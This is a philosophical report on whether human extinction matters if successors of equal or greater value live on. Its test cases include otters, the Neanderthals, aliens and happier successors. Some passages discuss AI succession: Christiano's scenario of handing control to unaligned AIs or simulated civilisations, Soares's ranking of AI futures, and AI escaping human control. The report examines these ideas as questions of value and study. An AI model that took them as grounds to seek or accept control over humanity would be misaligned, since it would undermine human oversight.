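# Does human survival matter if value continues? Aliens, Neanderthals, other species and happier successors as test cases

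## The question, and what the test cases hold fixed

The ethics of human extinction is a branch of moral philosophy that asks whether, and why, it would be bad or wrong for humans to die out. Most writing on the subject assumes that nothing like humans would come after them. A narrower question is whether the world would lose anything important if humans disappeared but other beings carried on, with lives at least as good.

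In a simple version of the question, people have fewer and fewer children over the next two centuries because fewer and fewer want any, and in 2226 the last human being dies of old age. By then ten billion beings of another kind live on Earth, as happy as ten billion humans would have been. They do physics, write songs, fall in love and keep the old libraries open. Is this outcome any worse than one in which the ten billion are human?

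In this report, successors are the beings that live on in place of humans, and a replacement is any change that leaves successors and no humans. The report considers four cases. In the first, the line of apes that led to humans dies out early, and some other animal develops language, science and morality. Nobody loses a life or a home, because humans never existed. The second is historical. The Neanderthals, close relatives of modern humans, vanished about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into their territory. The people who now judge that replacement descend from those who carried it out. In the third, benevolent aliens, wiser and kinder than humans, conclude that the world would be better without humanity. The British philosopher Bernard Williams used this case to ask whose side a human being should take. The fourth is a painless handover, in which people stop having children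 and leave the planet's resources to happier minds, perhaps artificial ones. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that humans ought to do this.

### Species-neutrality

Someone who thinks that nothing has been lost in 2226 probably accepts species-neutrality, the view that if two outcomes differ only in which species the beings in them belong to, neither is better. An outcome here is a whole history of the world, and "better" means better from no particular person's standpoint. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) uses the words this way, though it compares only histories that share the actual past.

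"Neither is better" is not precise enough, because two things can be unequal even when neither is better. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, borrows an example from Derek Parfit. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but one more good paper from Einstein would not have made him the greater, so they were not exactly equal either. Species-neutrality is a stronger claim. If X is a world of humans and Y is the same world with only the species changed, then for any third world Z, X is better than Z exactly when Y is.

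The definition leaves open what makes an outcome valuable. A welfarist, who thinks the value of an outcome depends only on how well off the beings in it are, has to be species-neutral. Someone who thinks knowledge or art is good in itself can also be species-neutral, as long as they don't think it matters which species has the knowledge or makes the art. Species-neutrality also doesn't imply that a mouse matters as much as a person, since mice and people differ in what they can think and feel, not just in species.

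The definition of "humanity" should not decide this argument. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who both write on existential risk, define the word broadly. Bostrom takes it to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord wants it to cover any new moral agents that humans give rise to. As Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’*, humanity could then continue without a single human. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, writing in Salon (2023), offers more useful terms. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, and in final extinction, it also leaves no successors. The story of 2226 is a terminal extinction but not a final one.

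Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* gives a harder borderline case. Environmental damage drives humanity's descendants to evolve into a new species, but they still speak some of our languages and appreciate most of our culture. None of them is one of us if people are essentially organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*, but perhaps all of them are if people are essentially minds. Species-neutrality doesn't depend on which view is right, provided that "human" in its definition means only *Homo sapiens*.

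### From a better outcome to a reason to act

People often run together three claims about replacement. Assume the same number of lives throughout.

1. *Equal value*: if the successors' lives are as good as human lives would have been, the outcome is equally good.
2. *Greater value*: if the successors' lives are better, the outcome is better.
3. *Reason to replace*: people therefore have reason to bring the replacement about.

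Neither equal nor greater value is enough to justify replacement. Suppose two families want the same house by the sea, and whichever misses out will live in a duller flat inland. The Smiths hold the lease. If the Joneses would enjoy the house exactly as much, swapping the families gains nothing. If the Joneses would enjoy it more because they love swimming, the outcome in which they have the house may well be better. But the Smiths are still entitled to stay, and a landlord who threw them out would wrong them.

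The inference lacks a premise that links value to action, such as that one should always produce the best available outcome, whoever has to give way for it. Mogensen doesn't assume this. He takes the ranking of outcomes to have some bearing on what people ought to do, and allows that other things may matter too. That seems right, and it means that whether greater value gives a reason for replacement depends on how strongly one reads "reason". If better outcomes always provide some reason, which promises, rights or loyalties may outweigh, then greater value gives a weak reason for replacement, but doesn't show that anybody should go ahead with it. Equal value gives no such reason, and any loss in the transition would count against replacement.

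The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason to refuse the swap. He defended a conservative view that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with a more valuable one, because they value the thing itself and not merely the amount of value it contains. Cohen thought this view incompatible with always maximising value. Mogensen replies that the two can be compatible if the ranking of outcomes gives weight to how long valuable things last. Someone attached to humanity might therefore grant that the happier successors make a better world but still see no sufficient reason to step aside, or might argue that losing something valuable keeps the world from being better.

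The forum essay *Why I am not a successionist* takes roughly this position. It favors a future in which humanity's actual descendants spread across the planets, even if that happens more slowly and yields less total welfare. It argues against the idea that an artificial successor could be better in a way that means people should choose it. But it accepts that successors could have value, since it says building a worthy one would be worth the effort if extinction were close to inevitable.

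### What kind of verdict?

A person who judges one of these cases might be saying that the outcome is better or worse, that bringing it about is permissible or wrong, or that it is fitting to regret it. Even in ordinary situations, one of these judgments can be right without the others. For example, the last speakers of a small language might raise their children in a bigger one. The children gain friends and work, nobody acts wrongly, and the outcome may be better on the whole. The grandparents' sadness is still fitting, because it doesn't depend on thinking that the outcome is worse overall.

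This matters when reading the literature, because an argument offered for one kind of verdict may support a different one. Finneron-Burns considers machines that carry on science, culture and flourishing after humans are gone. She draws on Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Which species has these capacities may not matter from the first point of view, but humans feel kinship with their own kind. She concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. Kinship looks like a good reason for regret, and perhaps for partiality, which means giving extra weight to one's own group without claiming that its members are worth more. Whether kinship can support "no better" is less clear, because the machines' lives are presumably good for the machines, and an impartial ranking would have to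 count that.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Extinction has two parts, and either might be bad. One is the process of going extinct, with whatever pain, fear and early death it involves. The other is the state of being extinct afterwards. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. The total badness of extinction is the badness of the process plus the badness of the state. In the 2226 case, the process is only slightly bad because nobody dies early, though the last generation may be lonely. If the outcome is seriously bad, the badness has to lie in the state.

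Torres sorts views about extinction into three families, which differ over S. Equivalence theorists, including Torres (with some qualifications), think S is zero, so extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. Further-loss theorists think S is positive, because without people there would be no happiness, knowledge, art or whatever else they consider good. Pro-extinctionists think S is negative. Most of them abhor killing, but they think the world would be better once humans were gone.

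In his best-known comparison, Parfit considered three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference is greater between the first two or the last two. An equivalence theorist thinks the deaths of the final 1% are bad in the same way as the others. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was by far the greater, because killing the final 1% also prevents all future generations. A pro-extinctionist can agree that each death makes the war worse and still think the world is better after humanity is gone.

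But Parfit's comparison ends with nobody left. What happens if successors remain?

Equivalence theorists have the least to revise. They already set S at zero, so they hold that a voluntary handover is not bad and a massacre is terrible, whoever inherits the Earth. Successors could affect only G, either by doing the killing or by giving the last humans some comfort about what comes next.

For further-loss theorists, the answer depends on what they think the world loses. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. His concern was the loss of happiness, so if equally happy beings take over, S falls to zero and his objection no longer applies. A theorist who cares about unfinished work, such as a complete science of the universe, will want to know whether the successors mean to finish it. Johann Frick, as Mogensen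 reads him, thinks that humanity is valuable in itself and that people who recognise this will care about its continued existence. On that view, it is not obvious that successors would make up for the loss of humanity, however well they live.

Pro-extinctionists are also divided. David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a harm, thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life, so he would have little reason to welcome a planet of conscious successors. An environmentalist who wants humans gone for the sake of other species will want to know how the successors treat the forests. Torres also counts as pro-extinctionists people who want *Homo sapiens* to give way to something superior, many of whom would regard a lifeless universe as a catastrophe. They are further-loss theorists about value and pro-extinctionists about the species, and the two positions are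 consistent.

### How a controlled case works

A thought experiment about replacement holds fixed whatever makes an outcome good and changes only the species. If someone then judges the outcome differently, species matters to that person. But it is difficult to make sure that nothing else has changed.

In *Would it be bad if humanity were to become extinct?*, the philosopher Neil Levy works through a short series of such cases. In the first, an asteroid hits the Earth in 300 years and the survivors die in the long winter that follows. In the second, humanity ends by interbreeding with spacefaring aliens. Levy finds the second far preferable, and still prefers it when the asteroid kills everyone instantly and painlessly. Next he removes biological continuity by imagining that humans die out but alien archaeologists recover their knowledge and culture, which become part of a galactic conversation.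 He likes this less than interbreeding but doesn't think it would be a catastrophe. He concludes that much of the harm in extinction comes from the end of a cultural conversation.

One commenter objected that the asteroid is bad for the people it kills, each of whom has plans and desires, while the people who interbreed presumably enjoy themselves. Painless death doesn't remove that difference, because it still cuts lives short. Levy replied with a better version, in which everyone dies ecstatically at a great age, and said that he still felt some loss. But the series can't settle whether species matters, because it never compares humans carrying on with successors carrying on equally well. Levy varies whether anything continues, and how directly, which provides evidence about how much it matters that value continues, but little or none about species-neutrality.

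A test case can also keep the species and remove the value. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys people's ability to reason. The victims remain *Homo sapiens*, but they have no complex language, art or science, and she judges that humanity has ended even though humans still exist. If she is right, the survival of the species isn't enough to preserve what people care about, but it may still be necessary. Testing whether it is necessary requires the reverse case, where the capacities survive and the species doesn't. Finneron-Burns judges that humanity has ended in that case too.

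Fanciullo varies the quality of future lives in small steps to test views on which humanity has some value beyond the welfare of the people in it. He imagines humanity ending in, say, 2200 through a lack of new births, so that early deaths don't distort the comparison. He compares this with an endless future of lives just barely not worth living, then improves those lives one at a time until all are just barely worth living. Anyone who believes in the extra value has to say at what point continuing stops being worse than extinction, and Fanciullo thinks any answer will either be arbitrary or make the extra value tiny.

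The same method can be applied to replacement. We can hold the humans' welfare fixed, start the successors at the same level, and raise theirs a little at a time, with everything else equal. A species-neutral judge prefers the successors at the first step. Someone who gives weight to human survival switches only when the difference in welfare is larger, and the size of that difference measures the weight. Fanciullo's charge of arbitrariness would apply here too, though it seems less damaging than he supposes. People trade pay against free time without being able to defend an exact rate, and few would conclude from this that free time has no value.

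In each of the four cases, something besides species tends to vary. The aliens want humans gone and the humans want to stay, so people who side against the aliens may be objecting to coercion. People who judge the fate of the Neanderthals owe their existence to it. The handover requires people to give up having children, which many want for its own sake, and if the successors are machines, people may doubt that they feel anything. The case of a species that evolved instead of humans has the fewest of these complications, since nobody dies or gives anything up. But removing the victims means that the two worlds have no human past in common, so the successors cannot inherit anyone's work or remember anyone who came before.

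## If another intelligent species had evolved instead of humans

Suppose that six million years ago a long drought kills the small population of African apes from which humans would have descended. Otters survive. They already have nimble paws and crack shellfish with stones, and over the next few million years one line of them evolves larger brains, moves onto land and learns to talk. By now eight billion of their descendants live in cities. They have physics, novels, law courts and long friendships, and their lives go as well as human lives do. No human ever existed, so no human died to make room for the otters or lost anything to them. Is their world worse than ours?

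Many people would find nothing to regret if another intelligent species had evolved instead of humans, since no human would have been harmed and no human project cut short. If otters had been that species, an otter philosopher could ask whether it would have been worse if her ancestors had died out and some ape had built the cities. If she said it would have been a great pity because there would have been no otters, we would probably think her a little vain. Humans who say the same about themselves have no better evidence than she has. Humans and otters could each be glad to exist and love their own kind most, but they can't both be right that their own world is impartially better.

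### From the verdict to species-neutrality

It takes several premises to get from this verdict to species-neutrality:

1. The otter world is neither worse nor better than the human world.
2. If the otters were slightly happier, their world would be the better one, and if the humans were slightly happier, ours would be.
3. Apart from species, the two worlds don't differ in anything that affects their value.
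4. If species makes no difference to the comparison of these two worlds, it makes no difference to any comparison.

Premise 2 rules out the possibility that the worlds are like Einstein and Bach, neither of whom is greater, though they aren't exactly equal. It is less obvious than premise 1. Someone might accept that the otter world is no worse than ours, but hesitate to say that one more pleasant afternoon for one otter would make it better than the whole of human history. They might hesitate only because it is hard to imagine two histories in such detail, or because the two really are hard to rank.

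Premise 3 rules out compensation. Even if being human had value of its own, the two worlds could be equally good if the otters had better music to make up for the difference. The case is meant to prevent this by making welfare, knowledge, art and friendship equal in both worlds.

Premise 4 seems the weakest. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child, and few people think the world would have been worse for it. It would still be odd to tell them that they lose nothing if their daughter emigrates for good and an equally charming girl moves into her room. Similarly, it may not have mattered which species came to write the novels, but now that humans have, their survival may matter. Anyone who shares Cohen's conservatism about existing value will say that it does. Mogensen's question about human survival concerns only futures that share our actual past, so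 someone could accept the claims above about the otters and still be undecided about his question.

The parents' sadness is fitting, and they may reasonably be partial to their daughter, but neither fact shows that the outcome is worse. So premise 4 fails if the verdict is about regret, but it might still be true if the verdict is about which outcome is better.

### Does the verdict depend on the otters?

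People might find the otter world harmless because it contains no humans to be harmed. The philosopher Walter Glannon, writing about human extinction on a BMJ blog, holds that merely possible people have no interests, and that after extinction the world will be good or bad for no one. The otter world is good or bad for the otters, but it isn't bad for any human. Someone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse *for* somebody would therefore find nothing to regret, even if the otters had never become intelligent.

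We can check for this by adding a world in which the apes die out and no other animal ever learns to talk. Nobody misses humans in this wordless world either. People who think it no worse than ours were responding to the absence of victims, so we can't learn from their judgment about the otters whether they think species matters. Someone who thinks the wordless world is much worse than ours, but the otter world isn't, must think that the otters make up for the missing humans, which is the judgment the argument needs. I expect most further-loss theorists to answer this way, at least if the losses they have in mind are happiness or knowledge, and most equivalence theorists to see nothing wrong with either world.

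### Humans with whiskers

Another worry is that we made the otters' civilisation "of equal worth" by giving it everything we like about our own, including novels and law courts. Perhaps we have only imagined humans in otters' bodies, and approve of them for that reason.

This objection doesn't refute species-neutrality, because the definition involves changing only the species. If people don't mind the otters' whiskers, then biological species doesn't matter to them, which is all species-neutrality means. But the objection does limit what we can conclude, because any real species that evolved instead of us would have differed from us in much more than appearance. People who approve of the familiar otters wouldn't necessarily approve of that species.

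We can imagine progressively stranger otters. They could compose in scents instead of sounds, which seems harmless. They could feel nothing for their young, or live as a hive in which no member has plans of its own. They could do excellent physics without being conscious. Most people will become unsure somewhere along this series, but that may be because they doubt that much of value is left, not because they are loyal to *Homo sapiens*.

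Writers who compare actual species also tend to ask about character. The forum post *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, on what would follow if another species took our place and spread through space. He thinks bonobos might have turned out more compassionate than humans, and chimpanzees much less so. On balance he expects a replacement to be less compassionate, because humans happen to value compassion a lot and a randomly chosen species would probably value something else more. His worry would apply equally to a human society that had stopped caring about compassion.

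### Intelligence evolving again

In the forward-looking version, humans die out next century from a disease that infects no other animal, and thirty million years later the descendants of baboons build cities. According to Scientific American's *Who Might Replace Us?*, the journalist Alan Weisman gives baboons a reasonable chance of succeeding us, partly because they adapted to life on the savanna, as our ancestors did, when Africa's forests shrank. The disease is terrible for the people it kills. But if the baboons' civilisation were certain to arise and to be as good as ours would have been, a species-neutral judge who cares about the total value of the future would count only the delay as a further loss.

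If humans died out, another intelligent species would not be certain to evolve. The philosopher Toby Ord told Big Think that re-evolution gives us a kind of safety net, but that the chance is much smaller than people imagine. He points out that humans appeared about four and a half billion years after the Earth formed, and that the planet will probably be too hot for complex life in another 500 million. The article itself, however, calls the return of intelligence an overwhelmingly safe bet. It cites the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who argues that evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions. Eyes and wings evolved several times in unrelated lines, and crows, dolphins and octopuses all solve problems. Another palaeontologist, Stephen Jay Gould, thought that a second run of evolution would end quite differently.

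The examples of convergence support the claim that clever animals would appear again. They provide less support for the claim that one of those animals would do science, since that has happened only once as far as anyone knows. We also can't infer much from the fact that it happened here, because anyone able to ask the question will find that their own planet produced a species that does science, however rare such species are.

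How much extinction matters depends partly on how likely another intelligent species would be to evolve after us. William MacAskill, who wrote *What We Owe the Future*, told Ord in a 2023 exchange, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, that one could reasonably put the probability of another technological species evolving on Earth at 90%, give the same probability to aliens settling the regions of space that we would have settled, and expect such civilisations to be about as valuable as ours. If only the chance of re-evolution counts, extinction loses a tenth of the expected value of the future, which is still enormous. If both chances count and are independent, the probability that nobody replaces us is 1%, and preventing extinction would mostly affect how space is used, and only rarely whether it is used at all. Ord replied that he thinks it more likely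 that we are alone in the part of the universe we could ever affect, though he took the alternative seriously. MacAskill offered his figures as an example of a reasonable view, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure these probabilities.

Whether another intelligent species could evolve after us also depends on what causes our extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, expect some life to survive unless the cause is a cosmic catastrophe, certain forms of nanotechnology or an AI that has escaped human control. A disease that kills only humans would leave baboons and nonhuman apes alive.

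Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat the probability of a new civilisation as a variable, and think we should welcome one less than a human future, if at all. They judge futures by the preferences we would hold after long, well-informed reflection. These probably depend in part on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so humanity's descendants are more likely than anyone else to act on them. Several people who read a draft disagreed, and expected their considered preferences not to depend on anything specifically human. Even if they are right, the reason to prefer humans disappears only if the other civilisation would arrive at the same preferences. It might not, since a baboon, for example, could still care mainly about rank however long it reflected.

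The chance that another intelligent species would replace us can weaken a pessimist's reason to want humans gone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe two people, Ana, who expects human expansion into space to do more harm than good, and Chris, who expects the reverse. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Ana values a human future at −10 and a baboon future at −16, while Chris values them at +10 and +4. If no species would replace us, saving humanity is worth −10 to Ana and +10 to Chris. If baboons have an even chance of replacing us, extinction is worth −8 to Ana and +2 to Chris, so saving humanity is worth −2 to her and +8 to him. The prospect of successors removes four-fifths of Ana's reason to want humans gone, but only one-fifth of Chris's reason to want them to stay.

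All of this assumes that another civilisation would do worse by our values. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* sets out the rival hypothesis that humanity would create about as much value per unit of resources as any other civilisation that spreads through space. Perhaps only species with certain traits get that far, and so they resemble each other. Or perhaps we know so little about the distant future that our best guess should be the same for every civilisation. There is little evidence either way. Anthony DiGiovanni, quoted in the post, notes that we have a sample of one. Humans have gradually extended their concern from the tribe to strangers and partly to animals, but they have also committed genocides and built factory farms.

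### Christiano's shuffle

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that we might have reason to hand the world to another evolved civilisation on purpose. He was asking which AIs would be good successors even if they were unaligned, meaning that they weren't trying to do what their makers wanted. He counted a successor as good if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction counts as zero, the successor's future has to be worth more than nine tenths as much as the future with an aligned AI.

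To show that something could pass, he described an admittedly implausible way of building an AI:

1. We simulate the Earth on computers, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution inside the simulation produces a civilisation.
2. Shortly before its members reach our level of maturity, we show them the real world and hand them control of it. Since they run on fast computers, they could soon overtake us.
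3. Now imagine that every civilisation in the universe does this. Each gives up its home and receives a new one from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks that this shuffle would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction.
4. Selfish civilisations would spoil it by accepting a new world and keeping their old one. So we first test whether the simulated people would hand over control in our position, and release them only if they would.
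5. We can't rule out that we are inside such a simulation ourselves, with someone testing us. That gives even a selfish civilisation a reason to be generous.

The details of Christiano's argument are strange, but its basis is something like the golden rule. He would be uneasy about the people of Earth cheating the people of Alpha Centauri for much the same reasons he would be uneasy about one country cheating another. He also doubts that small differences in origin matter much, such as whether the simulated planets are 10% smaller than real ones.

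One commenter pointed out that the test in step 4 is harder than it looks. A civilisation that would hand its world to anybody is a bad choice, because releasing it amounts to releasing a random civilisation. So we need to know whether the simulated people would test their own successors properly, which depends on how those successors would treat theirs, and so on. Christiano thought anyone who could rerun evolution and watch could manage such predictions, but the commenter thought we understand alien societies too poorly to make them.

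We would presumably be happy to see these people take over because we expect them to be kind, curious and so on. In the most relevant reply, another commenter argued that this makes them aligned with us in the sense that counts, even though nobody designed them to be. An unaligned AI would then be a good successor only if it were aligned in this sense. Someone else responded that Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. The simulated people don't fit that definition because they are pursuing their own purposes, which we happen to like.

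That settles the dispute about the word, but I think the commenter was right about the substance, because Christiano's test is about values, regardless of species. He still preferred an aligned AI to the handover, because it would leave people time to think before doing anything irreversible. He roughly guessed that good unaligned successors could recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment, and he said that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%.

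### Caring which values the successors have

Nate Soares, who also works on AI safety, compares futures run by humans, aliens and machines. For aliens, he imagines picking an evolved species at random and giving it what it would want if it knew more, thought faster and were more the species it wished to be. He ranks the outcomes roughly as follows, from best to worst:

1. humans whose superintelligent AI helps them achieve what they would want on reflection
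2. humans who never build superintelligence and somehow avoid being conquered
3. a randomly chosen alien species
4. the kind of superintelligent AI that he expects people to build by default

He has a vague intuition that a great deal of value disappears at each step, but he still expects the alien future to be much better than an empty universe. He calls his estimates off-the-cuff.

Soares ranks humans first because of what he expects other minds to value, not out of loyalty to his own species. He says that machines can be people and deserve the same respect as biological ones. He would be glad to meet aliens even though humanity would then control fewer stars, and he is happy for our descendants to replace themselves with an entirely new kind of mind. But what humans care about is complicated and came out of a particular evolutionary history, so a species with another history would probably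 care about other things. Aliens rank above the AI because evolution shaped them too, which makes some overlap with our values more likely. He also suspects that consciousness is partly an accident of our evolution, and gives odds of only 1:2 or 1:3 that many advanced alien species are conscious rather than few.

The estimate for AI may be too low. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later reply to Christiano, suggests that such low expectations often come from the stereotype of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. If real systems turned out to want more varied things, or to feel more, a species-neutral person would have to rank them higher in the table.

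Soares imagines ant-like aliens who are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a gentler people without advanced technology. Someone who thought tolerance meant treating all values alike would have to compromise between the two. Soares would protect the Fuzzies, preferably by trade rather than war, while still caring about the ants' welfare. He admits that this concern for everyone is a human value, and that the ants may not share it. But he doesn't think that makes it a bias towards humans, any more than a citizen's opposition to nationalism is nationalist.

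An ant could defend her own ranking in the same way. Soares accepts this because he thinks no set of values is written into the universe to decide between them. The ant and Soares want different things from a world, whereas the human and the otter want the same things and can disagree only about species.

Species-neutrality therefore doesn't imply neutrality about values, the view that changing only the values of the beings in an outcome never changes how that outcome ranks. A welfarist could accept both views, because welfarists think only welfare matters in itself. But they would still want to know what the successors value, since successors who don't mind suffering will probably cause more of it. Someone who thinks art or friendship is good in itself has a further reason to ask, because successors who don't care about these things are unlikely to have much of them.

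We can find out which kind of neutrality someone lacks by varying one thing at a time. If Soares learned that a certain alien species would want on reflection exactly what humans would want, and was just as conscious, he would lose nearly all his reasons for ranking it below us. He might still have a small reason to prefer us, because he expects a fair outcome to reserve some share for kinds of fun that began with humans. And if he learned that humanity would become permanently cruel, he would presumably prefer the baboons.

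## The replacement of the Neanderthals

Unlike the city-building otters, the Neanderthals were real, and another group took their place. They made good tools, probably buried some of their dead and lived across Europe and western Asia for some 400,000 years. Modern humans then moved in, and after some thousands of years the Neanderthals were gone. Few people now seem to wish that the Neanderthals had won. If their replacement was no great loss, one can ask why ours would be.

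### What happened to them

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026). Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* gives a later date, saying that small groups lived in southern Spain 37,000 years ago and that the species effectively ended 34,000 years ago.

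Researchers offer four kinds of explanation, and all could be partly true. The Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, which may have died out through inbreeding and bad luck with births. The climate may have changed too much for them. Modern humans may have taken their food and land. Or the two species may have interbred until nobody was mainly Neanderthal any more.

Climate change alone was probably not enough to wipe out the Neanderthals. Marco Vidal-Cordasco of the University of Cantabria and his colleagues ran thousands of simulations of prehistoric Europe. Climate change often emptied whole regions of Neanderthals, but it drove them extinct in less than 2% of runs, according to Discover Magazine's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction*. Extinction became much more likely once modern humans spread in large numbers, because the newcomers kept Neanderthals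 from returning to places they had left.

The newcomers needn't have been cleverer or better armed. A preprint of the same study, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal*, found that their arrival raised the Neanderthals' risk of extinction even without any such advantage. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) had already shown that one of two evenly matched species could replace the other if it kept arriving from Africa. These models show only what could have happened, but they mean we can't infer from our ancestors' success that they were superior.

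The fourth explanation matters most for the ethics, since it might not involve anybody dying early. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) describes Neanderthal tribes of constant size that a few modern humans join from time to time. If newcomers make up a fraction *m* of the breeding adults in each round of arrivals, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after *n* rounds is (1 − *m*)^*n*. If two in every thirty breeding adults are newcomers, the Neanderthal share falls to about 0.5% after 77 rounds, which takes about 11,500 years with 150 years between rounds. Amadei and colleagues find that an *m* between 0.8% and 8% would be enough for almost complete replacement within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

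The genetic evidence fits this model poorly. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied the DNA of 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France, who overlapped with modern humans in the region, and found no sign of recent interbreeding. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a Neanderthal from Croatia, who lived about 40,000 years ago but had less modern human ancestry than one who lived in Siberia 80,000 years earlier. They reply that interbreeding was uneven, and that anyone still recognisable as a Neanderthal by then would have come from an unusually isolated group. That is possible, but it would mean the best-studied late Neanderthals were exceptions. The model also keeps the size of each tribe fixed, whereas a team whose work the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities describes infers a drastic fall in population between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago. Absorption probably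 explains only part of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

There may also have been violence. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, a study of the Neanderthals' habitat, notes that nobody has substantiated claims of direct confrontation, which does not rule it out.

Neanderthals and modern humans certainly interbred. In *All together now*, a newsletter article on genetics, Khan (2024) puts the Neanderthal share of most living people's DNA at about 2% on average. Geneticists generally assume that the share started closer to 10% and that natural selection then removed much of the Neanderthal DNA.

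### Holding the pass

*Neanderthal dilemmas* (2019), a blog post, considers the replacement from the Neanderthals' point of view rather than from the present, when it is easy to be content with the outcome. In its scenario, modern humans are migrating north through the only pass in the Zagros mountains. A band of Neanderthals occupies the pass and could drive them back. The band knows that if it doesn't, over the next 10,000 years Neanderthals will lose their territory and die out, and the newcomers' descendants will build a civilisation that covers the Earth and perhaps reaches beyond it. The post asks whether the Neanderthals should hold the pass or stand aside.

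The post considers whether the Neanderthals should have made way for an improved species, and whether they should have favoured life as a whole over their own kind. It rejects both suggestions, the second because a species that acted on it would not survive for long. It concludes that the Neanderthals should have fought if they really knew what was coming, since extinction would be bad for their genes.

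This is an implausible argument for a plausible conclusion. People have no duty to pass on their genes, and couples who decide against children aren't making a mistake. Besides, there is probably more Neanderthal DNA now than when the Neanderthals were alive. Even if it made up only 1% of the average living person's genome, eight billion people would carry as much of it as 80 million Neanderthals, and there may never have been more than 70,000 Neanderthals alive at once. Many of their genes have disappeared, but a band that cared only about spreading copies of its DNA might have done well to let modern humans replace it.

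A better argument starts from what the Neanderthals in the pass love. The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams (1979) writes in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* that he would strongly prefer the preservation of the human race to its replacement by "a more excellent species", and would think none the worse of himself for it. He compares this to wanting Welsh culture to continue even though something more excellent could take its place. He thinks a good person makes sacrifices for what they love, and sometimes imposes sacrifices on others where they have a right to. A Neanderthal could say the same about her own people. Bernard Williams's example of the aliens raises more sharply the question of whether loyalty to a species justifies this much.

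If the newcomers will eat the game that the band's children need this winter, the Neanderthals have an ordinary reason to keep them out. It is harder to say what they would be defending by preventing their extinction, which is thousands of years away and might come about without anyone in the band, or any of their descendants, dying early. Descendants who are never born are not victims either, so they can't be the ones the band is protecting.

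In a similar case, Adams imagines a society where few people want to be parents, and those few will have enough children to maintain the population only if everyone shares the expense. Existing members would on average be better off if they let the society die out over several generations. Adams thinks the society might well be justified in making them pay anyway, even though letting it die out would not wrong the children who would never exist. So the Neanderthal band may have a reason to prevent a distant and painless extinction. But taxing people who owe their existence to the same policy is easier to justify than attacking hungry strangers. The Neanderthals seem entitled to refuse to share the valley, but less clearly entitled to kill so that there will still be Neanderthals in 28,000 BC.

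The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because one is about which history is better and the other is about what the Neanderthals may do. They would be harder to reconcile if the band also judged that the world would be worse without Neanderthals, and we judged that it would not be.

### The parity argument

People sometimes appeal to the Neanderthals to suggest that we shouldn't mind being replaced ourselves. Spelled out, the argument would go something like this:

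1. Leaving aside any suffering along the way, the replacement of the Neanderthals was not a disaster for the value of the world.
2. If successors with lives at least as good as ours replaced us, that would be similar in every way that matters.
3. So, leaving aside any suffering along the way, it need not be a disaster either.

This argument is a reconstruction. The Neanderthal case seems to appear mainly in blogs, forum comments and popular essays, and few of them use it to make exactly this argument. In online debates about AI, people tend to cite the Neanderthals as evidence about whether a more capable species would displace us, not about whether that would be bad. An anthropologist writing in Sapiens considers how different the world might be if Neanderthals had survived instead of us. Adams and R. Jay Wallace, the philosophers who have written most usefully about hindsight, wrote about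 world wars and unplanned children.

*Neanderthal dilemmas* does apply the case to us, asking whether we should create a more capable being, artificial or genetically enhanced, if we knew it would inherit the stars and drive us to extinction. It gives no direct answer, because it holds that there are only species-specific values and that our concern for a glittering future is just another human emotion. If so, premise 1 and its denial are both just reports of what some species happens to feel. But the post infers this from the fact that evolution explains why we care about things, which isn't enough to show it. Evolution presumably also explains why we can count, but that doesn't make arithmetic a human prejudice.

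Premise 1 is that the replacement was not a disaster, which is compatible with a considerable loss outweighed by an even larger gain. Modern humans replaced a few thousand Neanderthals and now number eight billion. If a museum burns down and a hospital is built on the site, the town may be better off overall, but that wouldn't show that the paintings were worthless. To find out whether the change of species mattered in itself, we have to compare our world with one in which the Neanderthals kept modern humans out, grew to eight billion, and built cities and law courts of their own.

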